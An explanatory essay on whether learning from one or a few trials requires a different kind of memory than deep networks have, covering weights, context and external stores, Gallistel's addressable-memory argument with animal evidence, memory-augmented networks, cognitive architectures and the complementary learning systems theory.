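# Does learning from one or a few trials require a different kind of memory than deep networks have?

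## One-trial learning and the places where a deep network stores information

One-trial learning, or one-shot learning, is a lasting or usable change in behaviour after a single experience, or trial. A trial can be an example of a word, a statement of a fact or an attempt at a task. People often learn this way. Deep networks, the many-layered systems of adjustable numbers behind most current AI, acquire most of their knowledge through a huge number of tiny corrections, during a training period that normally ends before anyone uses them. Some researchers infer that a machine with general intelligence would need a kind of memory that deep networks lack. Others reply that the networks already have such a memory, or that memory isn't the problem.

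Take an invented fact. On Monday a colleague tells Ana, who has just started work in a large building, that the east lift goes to the fourth floor only if you hold a "tarn" against the panel, a tarn being the grey tag that reception lends to visitors. Ana hears this once. On Tuesday a courier turns up with a heavy box for the fourth floor, and Ana sends him to reception for a tarn. To match her, a deep network would need five abilities:

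1. **Generalising from one example.** Ana has heard about one sort of grey tag, and will still recognise a scratched one, or a blue one from a new batch, as a tarn.
2. **Storing it at once.** One hearing was enough, with no drill.
3. **Keeping it.** The fact outlasted the conversation, the evening and a night's sleep.
4. **Leaving old knowledge intact.** Ana still knows how ordinary lifts work.
5. **Using it in a new way.** The colleague never mentioned couriers.

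A system can have some of these five abilities and lack others. A notebook stores the sentence at once, keeps it for years and damages nothing, but it can't recognise a blue tarn or help a courier. A language model (a deep network that predicts text) has nearly the opposite strengths. With the colleague's sentence in the conversation, it can very likely give the courier the right advice, but in a fresh conversation the next day it has no trace of the word. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described this pattern in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). When Patel drafts an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites one and shows it the result, its next suggestions are good, but it loses that grasp of his style when the session ends. Anyone asking whether a system can learn from one trial therefore needs to say which of the five abilities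 they mean.

### Weights, context and external store

A deep network can have some of these abilities without the others partly because it can hold information in three quite different places: its weights, its context, and an external store.

The weights are the numbers that training sets. A training program feeds the network an example and measures the error of its output. For a language model, the error is large when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The program then computes the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the error would rise if that weight rose, and moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

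$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number. If a weight is 0.800, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new weight is 0.798.

One such step on the colleague's sentence makes "tarn" slightly more probable after "the grey tag is a". The network usually needs many steps before it produces the word reliably. A much larger learning rate could raise the probability more in a single step, but the same weights also store everything else the network knows, and a big step can damage that (interference). The information lasts as long as the weights do, or until further training overwrites it. The number of weights limits how much the network can store. In his October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel calculated the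 storage per token (a word or piece of a word) for a version of the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and a training text of 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits a weight, it is about 0.07 bits. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls what the weights hold a "hazy recollection" of the training text.

The context is the text or other input that the model can attend to while it produces an answer. Adding information to it takes no training. In a single pass, the network computes a set of numbers for each token, which it can use when it produces later tokens. In-context learning is learning a new task from such material without changing the weights. Patel put the storage for the same Llama model at about 320 kilobytes per token of context, some 35 million times the figure per token of training data. This ratio compares storage space, not knowledge. A single token from Llama 3's vocabulary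 carries at most about 17 bits, so most of those 320 kilobytes must be redundant or must describe how the token relates to the text around it. Still, the comparison fits what users see. Karpathy points out that a model asked about a book from its training gives a roughly correct answer, and a much better one when the chapter is in its context.

Information in the context lasts until the session ends or the text drops out of the window, the maximum length the model accepts. Cost and quality also limit the useful length. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on memory for AI agents, that performance degrades as the context grows. When the window fills up, the model can write a summary and continue from that, but Patel found this brittle. The coding tool Claude Code would undo an optimisation that it and Patel had worked hard for, because the summary didn't include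 the reason for it.

An external store is a set of records outside the network, such as text files or a database, which the system can write and later search. One write is enough to store something word for word, and the record lasts until somebody deletes it. Disk space is cheap, so storage capacity hardly matters. The hard part is retrieval, which means finding the right record and putting it back into the context, where all the limits of the context apply again. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* gives the example of someone with a broken cable box who books a repair visit and remembers that parking has been a problem before. The cable box is connected to parking only through the technician and the technician's car, so a search for "cable box" would probably miss the record about parking. Dorovatas and colleagues add that a store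 of separate records either keeps growing without bound or gets compressed so hard that it may lose something critical.

Ana's fact could be stored in any of the three places, but each has a different problem. Storing it in the weights would take too many repetitions. The context would no longer hold it by Tuesday. The external store would still have it, but the system would find it only if a question about a courier and a box led it to look up a note about a lift.

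### The argument for another kind of memory

The claim that this isn't good enough has the form of a short argument:

1. General intelligence needs online learning. It must learn from one or a few trials as they arrive, without a separate training period, and keep the result in a store that it can use later.
2. Deep networks cannot provide this.
3. What they lack is a suitable memory.
4. So a generally intelligent system needs a kind of memory that deep networks do not have.

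People who make the argument mostly leave out step 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A network might fail at one-trial learning because it has learned too little about the world to interpret a single example, or because its training never rewarded it for using what it had stored, and more storage would fix neither problem.

Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović made a full version of the argument in 2023. Voss is one of three people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 2002, for machines with the general cognitive abilities of a person. The first premise comes from the requirements listed in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023): an AGI must learn incrementally and in real time, be able to revise or unlearn what it knows, and have both short-term and long-term memory. For the second premise, they observe that language models acquire almost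 all their knowledge before use rather than through interaction, and that neural networks can lose the ability to do old tasks when they learn new ones. A companion paper a month later, *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), includes one-shot learning among the ways a human-like system must learn. In it, they object that the vectors (lists of numbers) a language model uses to represent things don't change after training, and they call for a long-term store of vectors that can change, which they build as a graph of concepts.

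Their requirements come from an analysis of human thinking rather than from experiments, which is reasonable for a first premise. The second premise is weaker as they state it. It holds for the weights and for the fixed vector the network starts with for each word, but the network computes further vectors from these, and those change with the context. These later vectors let a model use "tarn" correctly a minute after the word first appears.

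Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in Patel's October 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that models learn immediately from what is in the context, and slowly, over trillions of tokens, in the weights, but "miss something in the middle". People have episodic memory for this, a memory of particular experiences that lets you hear someone's name and remember it the next day. Legg attributes it to the hippocampus. He expected that models would need a change of architecture, not just more scale, because learning one specific thing fast and learning deep regularities slowly are different optimisation problems. But he saw no fundamental obstacle, and thought it conceivable that a single system could do both. If he is right, premise 2 is true only of current designs.

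By 2025 the missing ability was usually called continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge and skills without losing earlier ones. In his June essay, Patel called its absence "a huge huge problem" and the main reason companies couldn't use language models as they use employees. He compared the situation to a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. No notes, however good, would teach a student to play the saxophone this way. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. Karpathy agreed that October that models lacked this ability: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, also agreed, according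 to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), opened with the remark that researchers often name continual learning as a major missing component.

Some replies to Patel's essay agree that something is missing but don't accept step 3. Ryan Greenblatt accepts that models learn worse on the job than people but calls the gap one of degree. By his account, a person at work mostly notices that something went well or badly and updates on it, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could do the same for a model. Current models learn less from each update and are worse at judging their own work reliably. Both weaknesses are shrinking, and neither is a missing kind of memory. Another commenter, who worked on the forecast AI 2027, expected the gap to close gradually through extra training runs on data from the job, first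 weekly and then daily, and gave even odds of full online learning by the end of 2028. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel later described the AI companies' bet that training a model on millions of checkable tasks will give it a general skill that makes up for the lack of continual learning.

The best-known numbers in this debate are from October 2025. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide that into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each, following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4, from 2023, gets 27 per cent in total and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 57. For long-term memory storage, both get 0. This ability has three parts:

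| Part of long-term memory storage | Example of a test question | Worth | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associative: linking things that were unrelated | The name of a person met yesterday | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Meaningful: the gist of stories and events | The main conflict in a film shown last weekend | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Verbatim: exact wording or layout | An address mentioned earlier today | 3% | 0% | 0% |

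Khoja and Hiscott (2025) point out in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that this is the only one of the ten abilities on which both models score zero. Khoja also helped develop the definition. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows the same three zeros and adds that they lower any total in which strengths cannot make up for weaknesses. It rescales the existing scores, so it isn't a second piece of evidence.

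How much the zero proves depends on whether a long context or a searchable database counts as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say neither does. They treat a long context as working memory, and they call using either one in place of long-term storage a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't stretch to weeks of accumulated work, and that fetching facts from a database is no substitute for an integrated memory of one's own experience. Someone who thinks that context plus good notes *is* a memory will see the zero as a consequence of this definition, not as a finding. The scores also don't show how far newer systems have come, because the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present them still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, offers an opinion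 but no measured score, and expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs in a harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it keeps and which tools it can use.

Khoja and Hiscott draw a fairly mild conclusion from the zero. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough, while ordinary research and engineering will probably close the other gaps. They have in mind a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, probably smaller than the shift to pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that models already learn within the context and that one could even update the weights during it.

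### What "a different kind" means

Much of the disagreement about step 4 arises because "a different kind of memory" can mean a different place to store information, a different rule for writing it, or a different format.

A different *place* is somewhere other than the main weights, such as a file, a database or an added module. A different *rule for writing* replaces small gradient steps repeated many times with another kind of change, such as one that stores an item in one go. It can apply to the same weights. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats place and rule separately. It says that classical research on continual learning assumed that capability sits in the weights, that gradients change it, and that learning happens in a training stage before use. A different *format* means that the stored information is organized differently. Dorovatas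 and colleagues distinguish slot-based memories, which keep separate items such as snippets of text, from distributed ones, in which a network's weights hold many items at once. Deleting one item without affecting the rest is much easier in a slot-based memory, because the items don't share weights.

A proposal can change where information is stored, the rule for storing it, or its format, and keep the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a large network, which would keep changing with experience. Karpathy has suggested the same idea, with one adapter per person. If ordinary gradient steps train the adapter, the place is new but the rule and format are those of any deep network. A new place alone may not help much. Dorovatas and colleagues warn that when the external memory is itself a network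 that keeps learning, the forgetting moves there. A text file of notes differs from the weights in all three respects. Fast weights, which change during use to hold recent information while the other weights stay fixed, keep the distributed format but change the rule.

If a new place is enough, step 4 asks for very little, since any chatbot that saves notes about its user already has one. It is a much stronger claim if it demands a new format as well, and on that researchers divide. Five views are in play:

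- Intelligence needs addressable storage, as in a computer: separate records that the system can write once, find by an address or key, and combine freely.
- A fast memory must work beside slowly trained weights, catching single experiences and feeding them back so that the weights can absorb them gradually.
- Prior knowledge, not memory, makes one trial enough, because a learner who already knows what kinds of thing there are needs only one example to tell which kind this is.
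- A network's context already serves as its fast memory, so that better notes and longer contexts may be all that is missing; *Or: When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, expects them to amount to a quite useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027.
- Weights can learn from single experiences with better update rules; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that severe forgetting is "totally curable" by such means.

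People who hold the first two views accept the whole argument but disagree about what the new memory should look like. Those who hold the third view reject step 3. Those who hold the fourth reject step 2 because it leaves out the context, and those who hold the fifth reject it because it is based on the limits of today's training methods, not those of the weights.

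## The view that intelligence needs addressable storage, as in a computer

In their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*, Randy Gallistel, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, and Adam Philip King argued that animals such as ants, bees and birds find their way and their food by calculating. They argued that calculation needs a memory that accepts a value, keeps it unchanged and returns it to any later operation, as a computer's memory does. They thought the standard account of the brain did not allow for such a memory.

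Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, call for a memory that is read-write, addressable and symbolic. In a read-write memory, storage is separate from processing, and information comes back unaltered. In an addressable memory, the system can find an item by its location without knowing any of its content. A symbol is a stored item that stands for something in the world, such as a distance, and can be used in calculations about it.

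### What a jay stores when it buries food

Western scrub jays bury food in tens of thousands of places and dig it up over the following winter. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, draws on experiments by Nicola Clayton, Anthony Dickinson and their collaborators, who found that the birds remember what they buried in each place, when they did it, and which other jay was watching. Suppose it is day 10 and a jay has two caches, with positions in metres from its nest:

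| Cache | East | North | Food | Buried on day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 10 | Mealworms | 7 |
| B | −20 | 30 | Peanuts | 5 |

Each burial happened once, so everything in a row had to enter memory on a single trial. From other occasions the jay knows that mealworms rot in two days and that peanuts keep. It likes fresh mealworms better. Subtracting the day of burial from today's date gives three days for cache A, which is more than two, so the jay goes for the peanuts. To get there it needs another subtraction. If it is now 10 metres east of its nest, the course to cache B is

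$$(-20, 30) - (10, 0) = (-30, 30)$$

or about 42 metres to the north-west.

The bird's own position, (10, 0), is also a stored value. Animals can keep track of their position by dead reckoning, adding each new movement to the sum of all the earlier ones. Gallistel points out that this sum must not shrink over time, because an animal sitting still would then calculate that it was getting closer to home.

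The jay couldn't simply learn a response to each place, such as "dig here soon", for two reasons. First, it may not yet have the information it needs when it buries the food. Nagle and colleagues mention that jays avoid buried food that they learned was perishable only after burying it, so the bird must have stored what it buried, and when, before it knew how it would use the record. Second, there are too many possible calculations. With 30,000 caches there are about 900 million courses from one cache to another, and no genome could specify a circuit for each. Gallistel gives the number as ten billion, but the argument holds with the smaller figure too. A single subtraction circuit has to work on any two positions, so the brain needs some way to fetch the right two.

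Gallistel proposes that memory has addresses, which let a system separate a variable from its value. For example, "distance to the food" can keep its address while the number stored there changes from 10 metres to 15. An address can itself be stored at another address, so a memory can hold lists and hierarchies. Gallistel finds the same arrangement in DNA, where a stretch called the promoter serves as the address at which the cell starts reading a gene.

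### The case against connection strengths

Most neuroscientists think that learning changes the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The weights of a deep network are modelled on these strengths, and Gallistel's objections apply to both.

Gallistel objects, first, that a connection strength combines several facts that can't be separated again. In the traditional theory, it depends on how often two events occurred together, how close in time they were and how intense they were. Many different histories can produce the same strength, so none of these facts can be recovered from it. He also objects that a neuron can't read the strengths of its own synapses. In *The Coding Question*, Gallistel (2017) argues that the receiving neuron gets only $wr$, the strength $w$ of the synapse multiplied by the rate $r$ of the incoming signal. If $wr$ is 28, then $w$ might be 4 and $r$ 7, or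 $w$ might be 2 and $r$ 14.

This is correct about one weight with an unknown input, but a memory only has to return what was stored, not reveal its weights, and it can do that if the input is known. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* describes a model of insect navigation that does this. Sixteen values in the insect's brain represent the way home. When the insect finds food, a signal sets the sixteen output connections of a single "vector-memory neuron" to match those values. If that neuron later fires at a standard rate, $r$ is fixed and its output is a copy of the stored vector. The model therefore writes a quantity into synapses in one trial and can later use it to navigate. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* also defends network models of the ant against Gallistel, but accepts that something like his main claim must hold for more sophisticated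 cognition.

### Abrupt learning and the Purkinje cell

Gallistel also has experimental evidence from conditioning. In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), he, Johansson and colleagues report that in most conditioning experiments the response appears abruptly in most individuals. If synapses strengthen a little on every trial, one would expect behaviour to improve gradually instead. Published learning curves usually do climb smoothly, but they are often averages. If ten rats each jump from no response to full response on a different trial, their average rises gradually although no rat learned gradually. In *Slow or sudden* (2022), Moore and Kuchibhotla also question the belief in slow, incremental learning, which they call largely unchallenged in their field.

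An abrupt start to responding is weak evidence about storage, though, because an animal might build up a connection slowly and respond only once the connection passes a threshold. Gallistel and colleagues themselves cite a finding that rabbits learn the timing of a stimulus before they start to respond to it.

Their better evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal learns a single number, the interval between two events. An experimenter gives a signal and, a fixed fraction of a second later, a threat to the eye such as a puff of air. After enough pairings, the animal responds to the signal by closing its eyelid when the puff is due, so it must have stored the interval somewhere. The blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that normally fire 40 to 80 times a second. In a trained animal, some of these cells pause their firing after the signal, which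 drives the blink.

Fredrik Johansson and colleagues reported in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014) that a Purkinje cell can learn when to pause even if nothing in its input marks the time. The 2022 paper re-analysed recordings from three experiments. In each, the experimenters disconnected the ferrets' cerebrum and used electrical pulses in place of the signal and the puff.

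| Cells | Where the signal entered | Interval to learn | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Mossy fibres, two connections away from the Purkinje cell | 0.2 or 0.32 seconds | In 4 cells, the pause appeared on the second trial |
| 106 | The skin of a forepaw | 0.15 to 0.45 seconds | Longer intervals gave later and longer pauses |
| 22 | Parallel fibres, which connect directly to the Purkinje cell | 0.15 to 0.3 seconds | The same timing as with the paw |

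The experiment on 22 cells matters most because the experimenters stimulated the parallel fibres directly, bypassing any upstream neurons that might have done the timing. Such neurons could respond after different delays, and learning could strengthen or weaken the connection from the one with the right delay. In five cells the signal lasted 0.8 seconds although the interval was 0.2 seconds, so the end of the signal can't have ended the pause. A drug that blocks the main inhibitory inputs to the cell left the pause intact, while a drug against one receptor on the Purkinje cell abolished it. Gallistel and colleagues conclude that the cell times the interval, stores it and reads it out internally, probably in molecules.

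The evidence for one-trial storage is weaker. It comes from four cells, and the researchers began some recordings after the animal had already had a few pairings. Other cells took hundreds of trials, and non-human animals rarely blink at the signal before about ten trials. The paper therefore relies on the argument that unless the first trial leaves a readable record of the interval, the brain can't tell that the second interval is the same, so evidence could never build up. But a cell could keep a running average, moving a single estimate a tenth of the way towards each new interval, and reach the right value without an accurate record of any trial. It would still need a number that it could store and read, which is Gallistel's broader point.

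Later work has made the molecular explanation one candidate among several. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, model a memory for time that is inside the Purkinje cell but at its synapses. Garcia-Garcia, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*, found something like the bank of stopwatches when they recorded granule cells, the neurons whose fibres the ferret experimenters had stimulated, in mice waiting one or two seconds for water. The activity of many of these cells ramped up at different rates until the water came. When the wait grew from one second to two, the ramps became longer over about a week of training. Ordinary changes at synapses could turn this activity into a memory for the delay. The task was slower than an eyeblink and involved a reward,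 so the study doesn't show that the ferret results can be explained the same way.

*Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (Gornov, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and concluded that no single mechanism accounts for the learning. Synapses, the cell's own properties and the wider circuit all seem to contribute. Johansson and Anders Rasmussen co-wrote both this review and the 2022 paper.

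Some evidence comes from other animals. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (Trettenbrein, 2016) cites work on cultured neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which a memory survived the loss of the synapses that had grown during learning. In another study, mice lost a memory after a drug blocked the proteins that strengthen synapses, but the memory returned when the researchers used light to activate the neurons involved. But the connections between those neurons may have survived the drug, so this doesn't show that the memory was inside the neurons.

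### Piccinini's reply

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that dead reckoning and similar abilities need a read/write memory, but he denies that it must be digital or that neuroscience has no room for it. He points out that Gallistel and King concede in their book that continuing neural activity could serve as a short-term read/write memory and connection strengths as a long-term one. He finds their reasons for setting both aside unconvincing. He also says they attack a straw man when they portray neuroscientists as not believing in representations, because most cognitive neuroscientists do. Around the 1950s, researchers tested the theory that molecules store memories and gave it up for lack of evidence.

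Piccinini's complaint that there was no evidence for a molecular memory was fair to the 2009 book, but later results from Purkinje cells give the idea some support, at least for short intervals. His other objection has held up better. He notes that a digital computer is itself a specialised kind of neural network, so neural networks can clearly have addresses. Gallistel and King's animal examples show what memory has to do, but not that only one format can do it. Two neural designs from outside this dispute suggest that more than one can.

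### Neural networks with addresses

Vector-HaSH, a model of the hippocampus that Sarthak Chandra, Ila Fiete and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, stores its memories in connections but gives each one an address. Each address combines one state from each of several small groups of cells, like the wheel positions on a bicycle lock. Groups of 9, 16 and 25 cells, with one state per cell, give 9 × 16 × 25 = 3,600 addresses from 50 cells. Fixed random connections turn each address into a pattern in a larger layer, and return connections pull a damaged pattern back to the nearest valid address. This part of the network, called the scaffold, doesn't change when the network stores a memory.

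To write a memory, Vector-HaSH moves to an unused address and adjusts only the connections between the scaffold and the cells that represent the experience. To retrieve the memory from a fragment, it feeds the fragment back into the scaffold, which settles on the nearest address, and then reads out the complete pattern. As the number of memories grows, they gradually lose detail. In a Hopfield network, an older design without separate addresses, recall fails suddenly when too many memories are stored. A movement signal can also shift the address in Vector-HaSH, so the same network can do dead reckoning. These results come from simulations, so they show what such connections could do but not whether connections in a brain do it. The model also needs another system to supply the patterns and interpret them.

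The Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind introduced in 2014, comes closer to a computer. It is a neural network joined to a table of numbers, and it learns by ordinary gradient steps how to use the table. At every moment the network spreads its attention over the rows, with a share $p(i)$ for row $i$ and shares that add up to 1. It reads a weighted average of the rows and writes by partly erasing each row and adding something new:

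$$r = \sum_i p(i)\,M(i) \qquad\qquad M_{\text{new}}(i) = M_{\text{old}}(i)\,(1 - p(i)\,e) + p(i)\,a$$

Here $M(i)$ is the content of row $i$, $r$ is what the network reads, $e$ is how much to erase (from 0 to 1) and $a$ is what to add. If $p(3)$ is 1 and $e$ is 1, then $a$ replaces row 3. Because $p$ can vary smoothly, we can calculate during training how a slightly different choice of row would have changed the error. The network can select rows by their content or by moving along from the last one it used.

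Graves and his colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine to copy random sequences of up to 20 items, and it went on to copy sequences of about 100 with few errors. A standard recurrent network failed soon after 20. The Neural Turing Machine seems to have learned a copying procedure that works at any length. In 2016 Adam Santoro and colleagues gave a similar network handwritten characters that it had never seen, with arbitrary labels. It gave the right label 82.8 per cent of the time when a kind of character appeared for the second time. This is one-trial learning, but the network needed 100,000 practice rounds to learn how to use its memory, and the experimenters wiped the memory after each round. Gallistel cited a successor of the Neural Turing Machine in 2017 as a sign that conventional networks need an addressable store, but it could equally be taken as a sign that one is easy to add.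 Language models do something similar when they attend to their context, which works as a key-value memory.

### Architectures built on an explicit store

Some researchers have built whole systems around symbolic records. These cognitive architectures need almost no extra mechanisms to store a fact immediately, keep it, and leave older facts intact.

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University as a theory of human thinking, stores facts as "chunks" with labelled slots. Ana's fact about the lift might become a chunk with "tarn" in the slot for the object, "fourth floor" in the slot for what it opens and "reception" in the slot for where to get it. Once Ana finishes attending to the sentence, the chunk enters long-term memory in a single step. On Tuesday the courier asks for the fourth floor. A rule then requests a chunk with "fourth floor" in the second slot, and ACT-R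 returns the matching chunk with the highest activation, provided that it exceeds a threshold. The activation of chunk $i$ is

$$A_i = \ln\left(\sum_k t_k^{-d}\right) + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} + \text{noise}$$

In the first term, $t_k$ is the number of seconds since the $k$-th time the system stored or used the chunk, and $d$ is a rate of decay, usually 0.5. This term is larger for facts that are recent or often used. The second term adds support from the current situation. $W_j$ is the attention on cue $j$, and $S_{ji}$ is how strongly that cue is associated with the chunk, which is weaker when the cue is associated with many facts.

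For a fact that Ana has met once, the first term is −2.0 after a minute and −5.7 after a day. If the cues "lift" and "fourth floor" add 1.3 and the threshold is −2, the activation after a minute is −0.7 and she remembers. The next day it is −4.4 and, unless the noise is very large, she doesn't, although the chunk is still stored. Ten uses on Monday instead of one would have added about 2.3, raising the activation roughly to the threshold. In ACT-R, then, one trial is enough to store something but may not be enough to retrieve it a day later. Anderson and Philip Pavlik found that the formula predicts forgetting that is too fast between sessions, and in 2005 they corrected it by counting the time between sessions at about a fortieth of its real length. That would raise the activation of Ana's fact after a day to about −2.5, close enough to the threshold that noise would sometimes let her remember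 it.

ACT-R reproduces a good deal of human data in this way, including the finding that people recall a fact about a person or place more slowly when they know many facts about that person or place. But someone has to write the rules and choose the slots, and Ana could not work out from the formula that a blue tag is also a tarn.

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the 1980s, also has an episodic memory. It automatically saves snapshots of what the system is currently working with, and a later cue retrieves the best match. When Soar solves a problem by reasoning, it can also turn the solution into a new rule after one trial. Its weakness has been getting enough knowledge, and language models have helped with this. In 2024 James Kirk, Robert Wray and colleagues connected a Soar agent to a language model, which proposed goals for household tasks such as tidying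 a kitchen. The agent checked the proposals against what it could see and do, then stored the ones it accepted. After one pass through a task without a demonstration, it completed 77 to 94 per cent of the work, and all of it when a person could approve or reject proposals. Soar's explicit memory stored what the agent learned, but much of the knowledge that let it learn in one trial came from the weights of a deep network.

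Aigo, the system that Voss and Jovanović propose, goes further in making memory the foundation. A single graph holds everything, with concepts as points and relations as links, and perception, learning and reasoning all work directly on it. The same graph serves as short-term memory when some of its points are active. Voss and Jovanović argue that an ordinary external database would be too slow, and report that a million searches took under half a second in their graph and over twelve minutes in the database Neo4j.

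In August 2023 their company gave Aigo 419 short statements and then asked it 737 questions. Some statements corrected earlier ones. For example, the company told Aigo that Tina wants a dog and a cat, then that she only wants a cat. In a graph, this correction means removing one link. Aigo scored 88.89 per cent, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35.33 per cent, and GPT-4 scored under 1 per cent.

The test shows that an explicit store can take in and revise hundreds of facts after one presentation each. It provides little evidence about today's deep networks, because the company designed and ran it, and the version of GPT-4 it used could attend to only 8,000 tokens, which the statements and questions together probably exceeded. The test also did not cover the full design. The 2023 version of Aigo had no built-in support for the vectors that are supposed to represent its concepts, and it relied partly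 on hand-written rules. Voss and Jovanović listed the automatic formation of new concepts, which Aigo would need to recognise a blue tarn, among the things they still had to build.

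## The view that a fast memory must work beside slowly trained weights

An explicit store like Aigo's can learn a fact from one exposure but is poor at forming new concepts. Deep networks are better at forming concepts but slower to learn individual facts, which suggests using both. The idea comes from neuroscience. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, argued that the brain uses two learning systems. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns slowly and finds the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus stores a single experience at once and later reactivates it in the neocortex, changing the connections there a little each time. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares old ones.

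Twenty years later, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) extended the theory to machines, stating that intelligent agents must have both systems. The case for this strong claim depends on what goes wrong when a single set of weights has to do both jobs.

### Why one set of weights struggles to do both

A network can be as small as a single unit with two weights, which multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Such a unit could be trained to output 1 for a lift that works when you press the button and 0 for a lift that needs something more. Ordinary lifts have the input A = (1, 0), and with the weights (1, 0) the unit already gets them right. The east lift in Ana's building has the input B = (0.8, 0.6). It resembles an ordinary lift in most respects, so the unit outputs 0.8 when the right answer is 0.

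To learn this in one trial, the unit has to remove the whole error in one step:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - (\text{output} - \text{target})\,x = (1,\,0) - 0.8 \times (0.8,\,0.6) = (0.36,\,-0.48)$$

The output for B is now 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0, as it should be. But learning about this one odd lift has also reduced the output for A from 1 to 0.36, so the unit has lost most of what it had learned about the other lifts.

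The interference happens because the two inputs overlap. Correcting B changes the output for A by the error (0.8) times the overlap between the inputs (also 0.8), which is 0.64. If A and B had nothing in common, the correction would not change the output for A. But the overlap also gave the unit a sensible first estimate for a lift it had not been trained on. Interference and generalisation both come from this overlap, so removing one tends to remove the other.

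The weights (1, −4/3) satisfy both examples. The unit can find them by alternating between A and B and removing a tenth of the error each time. The output for A dips to about 0.72 and then recovers, and after roughly a hundred rounds both outputs are within about 0.05 of their targets. In an example this small, full-sized steps would also work if they alternated. A cleverer rule could find the weights in one step by changing only the second weight, which A doesn't use, and people who think weights can learn from single experiences are looking for such rules. With the ordinary rule, the unit has to keep going back to A.

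Larger networks have two more reasons to learn slowly. First, each experience is only one sample of how the world works. If the learning rate is 1, the latest sample alone sets the weight, whereas a small rate makes the weight an average over many samples. Second, in a network with several layers, the best change to one weight depends on all the others, which are changing at the same time.

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the problem by teaching a network about penguins. They first trained the network, designed by David Rumelhart, on simple facts about eight plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly, with 500 passes through the set. Then they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim and can't fly, in two simulations with the same learning rate. In the first, they presented only the penguin facts. The network learned them fast, but it began to treat all animals, and to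 a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. (Its answers about fish got slightly better.) In the second, they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones. The network took much longer to learn about the penguin, but it did so with hardly any damage to what it had learned before.

In a standard memory experiment, people learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, they can still recall more than half of the first. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave this task to a network in 1989, it lost practically all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

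Mixing old and new examples avoids the damage, but it requires the new experience to be available repeatedly, and Ana's colleague mentioned the tarn only once. Something has to store that experience until the slow learner has had enough practice on it, and according to the theory, the hippocampus does this.

### Pattern separation, pattern completion and replay

Kumaran and colleagues use the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and must learn from that one encounter to avoid the place. To store the experience without disrupting other memories, the hippocampus activates a distinct group of cells for each experience, even when two experiences are much alike. This process, called pattern separation, works partly because few cells are active at a time. Two experiences that each activated a random 500 of 1,000 cells would share about 250, while two that each activated only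 20 would usually share none. In the lift example, separation brings the overlap between A and B close to zero, so a full-sized correction for one does no harm to the other.

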